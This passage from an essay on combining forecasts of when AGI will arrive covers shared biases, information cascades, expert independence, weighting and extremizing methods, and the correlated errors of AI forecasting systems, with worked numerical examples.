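So far the group has had no lean in either direction. Now suppose that everyone's forecast also contains the same bias *b*, for example because they all expect AGI five years too early. The bias passes straight into the average, whose expected squared error becomes

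$$b^2 + \frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

Averaging more people's forecasts doesn't remove a bias they all share. If 300 people had a five-year bias and a typical error of ten years, their average would be wrong by about five years, even if the rest of their errors were unrelated. Adding an outsider reduces the shared bias only if she doesn't have it too.

On a single question, a bias looks like any other shared error. Over many questions, it produces errors in the same direction, so someone can notice it and correct for it. That is how we know that most groups underestimated AI's benchmark scores. Polling ten times as many people from those groups would have produced much the same underestimate. No such record of errors exists for AGI dates, so we don't know whether those forecasts are biased, or in which direction.

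A group can share a bias even if no one copies anyone else, for instance if AI companies mostly attract people who already expect AGI soon.

### Information cascades

A group can also go wrong because its members learn from each other. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly and wants only to be right.

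In a version of their model applied to AI, forecasters say in turn whether AI will automate most AI research by 2030. They start out thinking yes and no are equally likely. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 60% of the time. They hear all the earlier answers but not the reasons for them.

1. Priya goes first. She has only her own evidence, which points to yes, so she says yes.
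2. Luis knows from her answer what her evidence was. If his evidence also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose Luis says yes. Kim knows that Priya's evidence pointed to yes and that Luis's probably did. Even if Kim's own evidence points to no, yes is still 53% likely. She says yes whatever her evidence is.
4. Omar realises that Kim would have said yes either way, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also says yes. So does everyone after him.

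From Kim onwards, the group is in an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence, so nobody learns anything new from their answers. If Priya and Luis had disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out and Kim would have been in the same position as Priya. But if each person's evidence is 60% accurate, there is a 76% chance that a cascade starts after two people and a more than 99.9% chance that one starts within ten.

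If *p* is the accuracy of each person's evidence, the paper's formula for the chance that a long line of people ends up in the correct cascade is

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)} = \frac{0.6 \times 1.6}{2 \times 0.76} \approx 63\%$$

One person alone would be right 60% of the time, so listening to each other has made the group about three percentage points more accurate. If 300 people had answered privately, the majority answer would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

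An outsider who hears 300 people say yes, and assumes they answered independently, would multiply the odds by 1.5 for each of them and reach more than 10⁵² to 1. If the first two people started the cascade, the correct odds are 12 to 7.

A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. If Priya's evidence were 61% accurate and everyone else's were 60%, Luis would follow her even when his own evidence pointed the other way. The whole group would then rely on her evidence alone and be right 61% of the time instead of 63%. The model's term for someone like her is "fashion leader."

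But the model assumes that people can say only yes or no and don't share their reasons, and neither assumption fits AI forecasting very well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues explain in their 2021 review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that cascades generally don't form when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. If Kim could say 53% instead of yes, Omar would know that her evidence pointed to no. And if people could see all the earlier evidence, they would eventually settle on the right answer. Forecasters such as the AI Futures Project publish probabilities, models and pages of reasoning, so a pure cascade among specialists is unlikely.

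It's more likely among people who know only that a respected researcher has "short timelines" or has joined an AI company. Rounding can also hide information. The review describes people with 70% accurate evidence who must answer 0, 50 or 100% and are penalized by the squared error, as in the Brier score. Answering 0 or 100%, whichever the evidence favors, has an expected penalty of 0.30, while answering 50% has a penalty of 0.25. The first person therefore says 50% whatever her evidence is, and so does everyone after her. People who all say that AGI by some date is "about fifty-fifty" may together have much more information than their answers reveal.

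### What a second opinion adds

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether someone who can't judge a dispute for himself should side with the larger number of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is worth listening to, his opinion is evidence, but the agreement of a thousand followers adds no more.

Goldman supports this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that two people, X and Y, both believe a claim *H*. The strength of this evidence is the chance that both would believe *H* if it were true, divided by the chance that both would believe it if it were false. This ratio splits into two parts:

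$$\frac{P(X \text{ believes} \mid H)}{P(X \text{ believes} \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \text{ believes} \mid X \text{ believes},\, H)}{P(Y \text{ believes} \mid X \text{ believes},\, \text{not } H)}$$

If Y always agrees with X, the fraction on the right is 1/1 and her agreement changes nothing. The same is true if she agrees with him 80% of the time whether he is right or wrong, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Occasional disagreement therefore doesn't prove that someone's agreement is worth much.

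Y's opinion adds evidence if she is more likely to agree with X when he is right than when he is wrong. She might have evidence of her own, or she might look hard for a flaw in his reasons before agreeing. If she would agree 80% of the time when he is right and 40% when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that he is right. So agreement among a few careful people can be stronger evidence than agreement among many followers.

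Other philosophers think Goldman went too far. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, describes a related objection by Jennifer Lackey, in which you don't know the answer to a question on a logic exam and look at what three equally good classmates have written. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, but you saw Chad copy Beth. Lackey points out that Chad may have checked Beth's work first, or at least considered whether she was reliable, and in either case his agreement makes her answer somewhat more credible.

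In practice, people sometimes check a forecaster's record before deferring to him. Someone who adopts Kokotajlo's date after comparing the records of ten forecasters gives us some evidence about Kokotajlo's record. Goldman's formula can handle this case, since a person who checks is more likely to agree when the answer is right. But the evidence is about Kokotajlo's reliability, so a hundred people who had all read the same scorecard would add little more than one person would.

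A more important reply for AI is that experts may agree because they have all responded sensibly to the same good evidence. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse, and their forecast is no less credible because they use the same equations. If METR's time-horizon trend is a good guide to when AGI will arrive, competent people should reach similar dates from it without deferring to each other.

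An example from Barnett shows how far this reply goes. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, a method that is right 90% of the time. Millions of other people judge by how the chicken struts, which is also right 90% of the time. Everyone applies their method perfectly. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an outsider should consider the two equally likely. The millions count as one opinion because once you know what one of them thinks, you can predict what the rest will think. This is true even though they aren't copying each other and are as rational as Dawn.

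Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the votes of many expert panels all depend on one shared body of evidence. Adding members makes such a panel more likely to read the evidence correctly, but the evidence can still be misleading. Suppose a chart points to the right answer 80% of the time, and each person reads it correctly 90% of the time. One reader would be right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). As more readers are added, the majority's accuracy would rise toward 80% but not beyond it.

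An outsider should therefore put more effort into judging the chart than counting the people who trust it. A long record of successful predictions shows that the shared method for predicting eclipses works, but nobody has such a record for AGI dates.

Finnur Dellsén argues that, for a layperson, a consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence than unanimity. One reason could be that dissent shows people in the field are free to disagree. AI forecasters do fairly well on this test, since Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree in public and even close colleagues publish different dates.

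Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding autonomously from having a different perspective, and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely. Two forecasters who each build their own model from METR's data are independent only in the first sense. They wouldn't repeat each other's arithmetic mistakes, but they would both be wrong if METR's tasks were a poor guide to real work.

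### Signs of dependence among AI forecasters

Several timeline models depend on METR's time-horizon chart, which Wiblin calls "maybe the most-watched graph in AI", so a flaw in it would affect all of them. People debated one possible flaw during 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode recorded in January 2026, Wiblin (2026) said that a large part of the growth in time horizons came from giving models much more time to think, which also made them far more expensive. Some agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer. If the growth depended on spending that companies couldn't keep increasing, everyone who had extended the line would have been too optimistic for the same reason.

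People probably rely on the chart because few other measures are as good, which is reasonable. But their errors aren't independent, because a flaw in the chart could mislead many of them at once. The dependence is only partial, since people read the chart differently. Those who think that skill at tidy coding tasks carries over to other work get much earlier dates than those who don't.

*AI 2027* reached a very large audience, and Wiblin thinks the coverage definitely changed the mood. Anyone who took a date from the title would have adopted an earlier forecast than the writers held. Wiblin also says that the original model didn't account for AI research getting harder as the easy improvements run out, and that adding this moved the group's dates one to two years later. Readers who had adopted the group's conclusion were relying on a model with that omission. However, the writers had published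 their reasoning, and critics checked it.

Aschenbrenner and Karnofsky both described the field as small and close-knit, but social contact alone doesn't show that people's errors are related. Specialists in any small field know each other, and a friend who finds a mistake in your model improves your forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's two persuasion experiments, months of discussion between opposing camps hardly changed anyone's forecasts, which suggests that talking to people doesn't automatically make you agree with them. People may be much readier to adopt the views of friends they trust, but the experiments didn't test that.

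Karnofsky was unusually frank about how he and his colleagues first came to suspect that this could be the most important century in history. They had picked up most or perhaps all of the arguments from other people. On many important facts, he wrote, they were often "simply going off of our impressions" of what people who had thought hard about the subject believed. If those people were relying on each other in the same way, hardly anyone had checked the facts.

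His group then checked the arguments in its own reports, as Goldman would want, and the reports didn't all give the same answer. The "biological anchors" report gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2055. Another, which used only basic information such as how long people had been trying to build AI and how much effort they had put in, gave 13% by 2060. A group that only wanted to confirm its own view would probably not have published the 13%. Still, many of the reports came from one organisation, so agreement among several of them would be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number from unconnected groups.

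Karnofsky's account describes a few people several years ago. Nobody seems to have measured how often today's forecasters adopt other people's dates, and those who do may not realise it.

### The swings of 2025 and 2026

The most visible sign of dependence is that opinion has moved in waves. In early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, many people in the AI world began to expect AGI within a few years. In the second half of the year they became more pessimistic, and by early 2026 they were excited again. Wiblin thinks the mood has swung wildly since 2021, "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality".

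The forecasts moved much less than the mood. Wiblin reports the Metaculus medians for the start of 2025 and for January 2026, and the July 2026 figure comes from the site's own question list:

| When | Median date for AGI on Metaculus | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 years |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 years |

By mid-2026, Wiblin was describing a third great wave of AI hype, but the Metaculus date was still 15 months later than it had been at the start of 2025. Anyone who judged opinion from social media would have thought people had changed their minds far more than they had.

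Cascades could produce swings like these. In the 1992 model, everyone in a cascade relies on the evidence of the first few people, however many have followed them. A small piece of public news can therefore make people use their own evidence again, and the whole group may then change direction.

But people also change direction together when the facts change. The 1992 paper describes a possible cascade among 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village, who heard about a hybrid seed that yielded three times as much as their old one. None of them used it in 1945, and 60% did by 1947. Two years later only 3% did, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Yet every family could taste the maize for itself, and they would probably have given it up even if they had never spoken to their neighbours.

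To tell the two explanations apart for AI, we can ask whether each reason for a swing was new when people changed their minds.

| What moved people | New evidence at the time? |
|---|---|
| *Towards later dates, late 2025* | |
| Models trained to reason about mathematics and code didn't become good at things like booking flights | Yes |
| More than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time | Yes, but many people relied on one person's analysis |
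| Writing software is only part of AI research, and research gets harder | Mostly no; these were old arguments that got more attention |
| GPT-5 disappointed the public | Hardly; its abilities were on the existing trend |
| *Towards earlier dates, early 2026* | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 could finish long programming projects | Yes, and programmers could try it themselves |
| The rent for a 2022 AI chip rose by 50% after December 2025 | Yes, and it came from customers, not forecasters |

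The innocent explanation accounts for a good part of both swings. It explains the early 2026 swing better, because a company that pays more for an old chip isn't doing so to agree with people who forecast AGI. People had expected the chip's price to fall, since computing power had become about 30% cheaper each year for a decade.

Evidence is a worse explanation for the change in views in late 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no slowdown while people were becoming more pessimistic. They could reasonably have discounted the index because they were worried about messy work, which benchmarks don't measure, but that was just as true in the spring, when many of the same people were optimistic. The reaction to GPT-5 is also hard to explain as a response to evidence, because GPT-5 fell on the trend, and such a result shouldn't change a forecast based on that trend.

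The argument about thinking time shows how a whole group can share an error without anyone behaving badly. Wiblin thought the best public analysis came from the philosopher Toby Ord, who had to work from incomplete figures because the companies keep theirs secret. Ord's conclusion gave people a good reason to expect slower progress. By July 2026, Wiblin's list of the year's main evidence included the point that this effect "wasn't as big as believed". People who had relied on the analysis were using the best evidence they had, and they would all have needed to correct their forecasts in the same direction.

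The best-known individual case is the reversal by Andrej Karpathy, a famous programmer. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared the effect of the new tools to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

This is weak evidence that people follow the crowd. Wiblin says Karpathy changed his mind after trying the new coding agents, so Karpathy had direct evidence that he couldn't have had in October. His December remarks, as Wiblin quotes them, are about programming and don't give a new date for AGI. Someone could think that agents had transformed coding and still expect it to take ten years before AI can do the rest of a person's job.

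Other people's reactions to Karpathy matter more for counting opinions. A programmer who read his post and became more optimistic added to his evidence only if she also tried the agents on her own work. Tens of thousands of programmers reported doing so that December. But they were all testing the same model on the same kind of task, so their reports together are very strong evidence that the model could write software and much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to run a company.

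Wiblin writes that the arrival of capable agents surprised most people, including him. Many of them had moved their dates later during the autumn, and were too pessimistic about the agents that arrived in December. An average of their autumn forecasts about agents would also have been too pessimistic, even if each of them had thought the question through alone.

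## Ways to combine forecasts when few people are informed

Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares, and eight weeks of argument in the adversarial collaboration didn't get the two sides to agree. Someone who needs a single probability still has to combine the forecasts of people who disagree. A plain average gives every forecaster equal influence, so if only a few hundred people understand AI, their forecasts will have little effect on the result of a large survey. Statisticians and psychologists have developed several alternatives, but most depend on assumptions that are hard to defend for AGI.

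### Weighting people by their record

Risk analysts have used Roger Cooke's "classical model" since the early 1990s, on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes. It works like this:

1. The analyst asks each expert ten or so test questions from the expert's own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. The expert gives a range for each that should contain the answer 90% of the time, along with a middle estimate.
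2. The analyst checks how likely the results would be if the expert were well calibrated. If only four of an expert's ten ranges contain the answer, she gets almost no weight, because a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts.
3. Among the calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight.
4. The analyst uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the real question.

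In 2014, Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed a simple method called a select crowd. They ranked people by past accuracy and took a plain average of the top five people's forecasts. Across experiments and economic forecasts, this was safer than trusting the best individual or averaging everyone.

Five people can be enough. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, they are equivalent to 2.3 independent forecasters, and a crowd of any size would be equivalent to no more than 3.3. Adding less accurate people can easily reduce accuracy by more than the larger group improves it.

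Both methods assume that accurate forecasters stay accurate. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found that people with accurate records tended to keep them over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament.

A recent tournament for AI forecasting bots shows the select-crowd effect. Metaculus ranked 173 bots on one set of questions, then compared teams of the highest-ranked bots with a team of professional human forecasters on other questions. The top bot alone finished 4.5 points behind the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots finished about 2 points behind, and larger teams did worse.

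A select crowd doesn't always beat its best member. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a tournament about business ventures, combining the best human with the best language model gave worse predictions than that model alone. When one forecaster is far better than the rest, weighting them all equally loses part of that forecaster's advantage.

Learning how much weight to give each forecaster can help if there is plenty of data. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used language models' forecasts from ForecastBench to learn a weight for each model. In 11 of 16 groups of models, they found a pair of weaker models that together matched or beat the strongest one. The models in each group had more than 1,000 questions in common, whereas forecasters of AGI have no resolved questions about AGI from which to learn weights.

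Cooke's method weights experts by their accuracy, so for long-run AI forecasts it has to rely on substitute questions that resolve sooner, such as next year's benchmark scores or company revenue. But Lifland and Erdil could agree about every benchmark and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no visible link with beliefs about long-run risk, so weighting by accuracy would have barely changed the group's estimates of that risk.

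The weights also depend on how someone counts the evidence. If that tournament's superforecasters and domain experts started with equal weights, counting the four AI results that both groups had thought unlikely as separate surprises would raise the experts' weight to about 98%. Counting them as one surprise would raise it to about 71%. The choice of weights hardly matters for AGI dates, because LEAP's superforecasters and experts have medians of 2047 and 2050, and any weighting gives a date between them.

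Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other signs of skill to use when questions resolve too slowly to score, including how people behave while forecasting and how their answers compare with other people's. These signs could help identify careful forecasters, but they can't show whether a careful forecaster is right that AI research will run short of chips.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

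Prelec, Seung and McCoy designed a rule in 2017 for questions where most people are wrong and a minority knows better. It doesn't require the forecasters' track records. Everyone answers the question and predicts how the rest of the group will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it's a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. "No" is therefore more popular than the group predicted, and it's correct. Across several kinds of question, including trivia and medical images, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

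Suppose a survey asks researchers whether AI will automate most AI research by the end of 2030. Only 30% say yes, but on average the respondents expected 22% to say yes. A majority vote gives "no" and the surprisingly popular rule gives "yes".

To see why that could be right, suppose each researcher has private evidence, which points to yes for 30% of them if the true answer is yes and for 16% if it's no. Everyone knows these two figures and started out giving yes a 41% chance.

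| | Evidence points to yes | Evidence points to no |
|---|---|---|
| Chance they now give to yes | 57% | 37% |
| Their answer | Yes | No |
| Share of yes answers they expect | 24% | 21% |

Nobody is sure whether the true answer is yes or no, so everyone expects the share of people who say yes to be between 16% and 30%, with an average guess of 22%. The actual share is 30% if the true answer is yes, which is higher than anyone expected, and 16% if it's no, which is lower than anyone expected. The rule gives the right answer in both cases, although most people say no in both.

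This depends on yes answers being more common when yes is true. Suppose instead that 30% of researchers would say yes whether or not it was true, because they had all read the same persuasive essay, and that the others didn't know how widely it had spread. The rule would then give "yes" in either case. The few hundred people Aschenbrenner described could be like the minority who know the capital of Pennsylvania or like the minority who read the essay, and the survey results would look the same.

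The rule can also fail because of who answers the survey. If 22% of the whole profession would say yes, but those people are more likely to respond, the extra eight points reflect willingness to respond rather than knowledge. Even in a random sample of 100 people, chance typically moves the share by four or five points, so a gap of eight isn't conclusive.

I know of no survey that has applied the rule to AGI dates, but one on a related subject collected the kind of answers the rule needs.

 

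For *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), 67 experts estimated the chance that computers capable of subjective experience will exist by 2040, then predicted their own group's median answer. The 18 AI researchers and policy experts expected a median of 32%, but the actual median was 50%. The seven professional forecasters expected 30%, but theirs was 15%. If we took each gap between the expected and actual medians as a sign of hidden knowledge, we would raise the estimate based on the AI experts' answers and lower it based on the forecasters'. Caviola and Saad suggest that people who expect such computers early may simply have been more likely to take part.

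### Pushing the average away from 50%

Extremizing means moving a combined forecast further from 50%. The usual method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and raises them to a power *a*:

$$\text{new odds} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

Setting *a* = 2 doubles the log-odds. If everyone in a group says 70%, the combined forecast is then about 84%, because (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 and 5.4/6.4 ≈ 0.84.

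A combined forecast of 84% can be reasonable even if nobody in the group would go that high, because each person may have different evidence. Suppose Ines and Viktor both start at 50%. Ines reads about chip supply, Viktor reads about algorithms, and each moves to 70%, so each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who has read both sets of evidence should multiply the odds by 7/3 twice, which gives 84%. If Ines and Viktor had read the same report, that evidence should count only once, and the combined forecast should be 70%.

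Most groups are somewhere in between. In a simple model where everyone's evidence is equally good and its errors follow a bell curve, the correct power *a* equals the effective number of forecasters. For 300 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, that number is 1.25, so a unanimous forecast of 70% should become only 74%.

Peng and colleagues cite a second reason to extremize, from Baron and colleagues (2014). Nobody can answer above 100%, so random errors by a nearly certain person usually move her answer towards the middle. Correcting for this can justify extremizing slightly even if everyone has the same evidence, but not doubling the log-odds.

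The method can also mislead in AGI forecasts because few people start at 50%. Suppose Ines and Viktor both start at 10% for AGI by some date, and separate evidence moves each of them to 20%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by 2.25, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 4. Together they should multiply the odds by about 5, which gives 36%. The usual formula would instead double the log-odds of 20%, which gives 6%. That is lower than the 10% they both started with, even though both pieces of evidence favored AGI.

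Past AI forecasts also give little reason to extremize. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Doubling the log-odds would have lowered their forecast to about 1 in 1,800. They had probably all assumed that progress would be slow, so their agreement was no reason for extra confidence.

### Scoring people on what a panel will say

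*Improving judgments of existential risk* points out that the most policy-relevant questions may take decades to resolve. One way round this is to ask forecasters to predict what a panel of experts will say on a given date. The organisers can then poll the panel, score the forecasts and reward the best ones. This method assumes that the panel's opinion will be close to the truth, or at least closer than any available alternative.

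People can easily misread the results of LEAP's question about "rapid" progress by 2030. The first announcement said that the average expert gave that scenario a 23% chance. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute then corrected its text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose it.

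These sound alike but can be far apart. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 to choose it if it doesn't. The survey penalizes squared errors, so her best answer is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

$$0.23 \times 49 + 0.77 \times 13 \approx 21 \text{ panelists, or } 37\%$$

Working backwards is worse, because the same answer can come from very different beliefs:

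| How the forecaster expects the panel to vote | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|
| All choose "rapid" if it happens, none if it doesn't | 23% |
| 49 of 57 if it happens, 13 of 57 if it doesn't | Almost 0% |
| 40% if it happens, 10% if it doesn't | 43% |

Nobody knows how the respondents interpreted the question, either. The scenarios were three and a half pages long, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread what the survey asked. The correction makes the published sentence accurate, but it doesn't show what the experts actually believed about rapid progress.

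The institute's researchers defended the format, saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true and that nobody could score the forecasts without a panel vote. One of them, Ezra Karger, added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the LEAP report's five main findings. titotal accepted this as fair and noted that he had criticised only one of the 18 questions. He proposes asking people directly for their own probability, then asking a separate question about the panel that organisers can score.

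LEAP's AGI question avoids part of the problem because respondents estimate the chance that *most* panelists will agree that AGI exists, which is a real probability. Their answers still mix a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will argue about it for ten years should answer 2045.

Panel scoring has a more basic weakness if few people are informed, because a forecaster who knows better than the panel gets the best score by predicting the panel's mistake. This matters less when the panel judges something that has already happened, as LEAP's panel will in 2030, than when it gives an opinion about the future.

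### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2026, AI systems have been good enough at forecasting to count as another source. In July that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions often require judgement about one-off events.

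Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to the comparison in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while AI systems answer different and newer questions, so the scores need a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions reward quick access to data such as share prices. And if enough systems enter, one may beat the human score by luck.

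The company has an interest in human forecasters staying ahead, but the objection about the 2024 baseline is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists it among its own caveats. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The objection about luck is now weaker, since 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on data questions by July. Their results aren't independent, though, because the entries answer similar questions and many probably use the same underlying models.

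In a cleaner comparison, run by Metaculus between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same 99 new questions. The professionals' team won by 1.25 points per question, too little to rule out chance. A year earlier, their lead had been 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The professionals had three days per question and could read each other's comments, while the bots had 90 minutes, so the result compares the two teams as they normally work, not their reasoning under equal conditions.

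Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged in July that the best people and the best bots were too close to tell which forecast better. All of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. When Alexander asked two commercial systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, they put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. He admits that he rejected the systems' answer the first time it challenged his own views, but his reason is fair. Nobody has tested these systems on unprecedented events many years away, and AI specialists have sometimes beaten superforecasters on the future of AI.

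### Whether AI systems add independent evidence

When two AI systems give similar forecasts, such as 1% and 2.2%, their agreement may be less reassuring than agreement between two people, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini about 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between any two models' errors. At that level, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

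Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome, so their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated. If two people independently wrote down random probabilities, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.8. Spiro's correlation of 0.77 correctly shows that averaging the three models would improve their Brier score very little, but it doesn't show how much of the shared error comes from shared training and how much from luck that no forecaster could have avoided. The models were also old by 2026 and couldn't search the web.

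Better-designed measurements still show that language models make substantially correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice tests and a measure meant to separate shared mistakes from shared correct answers. It found stronger correlations among the more accurate models. If forecasting follows the same pattern, the most accurate models will also add the least information to each other's forecasts.

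A model whose forecasts differ from the others' can therefore add more to a combined forecast than its rank suggests. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but leaving it out of the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where being certain and right about every outcome scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The test had only 113 questions, and the researchers work for Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, but the result is what the theory predicts.

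AI systems may share errors with people as well as with each other. Spiro found that before ChatGPT came out, Metaculus users and the three models both overestimated the chance of events in technology questions by about 25 percentage points. That category had only 16 questions, so the match could be a coincidence, but shared errors would make sense because the models learned from human writing.

An AI system asked about AGI will probably read METR's chart, the Metaculus median and the best-known essays. It may weigh them more carefully than a person would, but it won't add a new source of evidence. Forecasters could get more from AI systems by hiding the human forecasts and giving each system different material. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), models given separate evidence avoided herding and revised their views more substantially than models given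 the same evidence.

### One question, three sources

Here are three invented forecasts for the earlier question of whether AI will automate most AI research by the end of 2030. Farah, an engineer at an AI company, puts the probability at 75%. A survey of researchers gives 10%, and extending the time-horizon trend gives 50%.

To combine them, we also need a starting probability, meaning what a sensible person would say before seeing any of the evidence behind the three forecasts. Suppose it is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Farah's odds of 3 to 1 are 12 times the starting odds. The trend's even odds are 4 times the starting odds, and the survey's odds of 1 to 9 are 4/9 of them. In the same bell-curve model as before, with *n* equally good sources whose errors have correlation *r*, the combined odds are

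$$\text{starting odds} \times \left(12 \times 4 \times \tfrac{4}{9}\right)^{1/(1+(n-1)r)}$$

The power shrinks as the correlation rises, so that evidence the sources share doesn't count three times.

| Correlation between the sources' errors | Starting at 10% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 84% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 63% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 54% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 45% | 40% |
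| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% |

With a 20% starting estimate, the same three forecasts can give a combined forecast anywhere from 41% to 84%. 84% is higher than any of the three because Farah's forecast and the trend would each reflect separate evidence for raising a low starting estimate. If all three sources rely on the same evidence, the combined forecast is their average in log-odds, and the starting estimate has no effect.

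The starting point matters most when the correlation is low. Someone who starts at 10% reads the trend's 50% as strong evidence for automation, while someone who starts at 50% reads it as no evidence. Even if they agree on all three forecasts and that the forecasts are independent, the first person ends up at 96% and the second at 25%.

Assuming the same correlation between every pair of forecasts is also too simple. Farah has almost certainly seen the time-horizon chart, while many of the survey's respondents may not have. If her errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the trend's errors, and neither is correlated with the survey's errors, a starting probability of 20% leads to a combined forecast of 49%.

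None of this corrects for a bias toward faster or slower progress. If AI companies mostly hire people who already expect fast progress, we might treat Farah's 75% as 50%. With a starting probability of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, that change alone lowers the combined forecast from 54% to 40%.

It would help to ask Farah what probability she would give if she had seen only public information. If she says 60%, her private evidence has doubled her odds, from 3:2 to 3:1. The survey and the trend, averaged in log-odds, give 25%, or odds of 1:3. Doubling those odds gives 2:3, or 40%. This method counts only the information Farah has that isn't in the public sources, and it doesn't require guessing how closely her errors match theirs.
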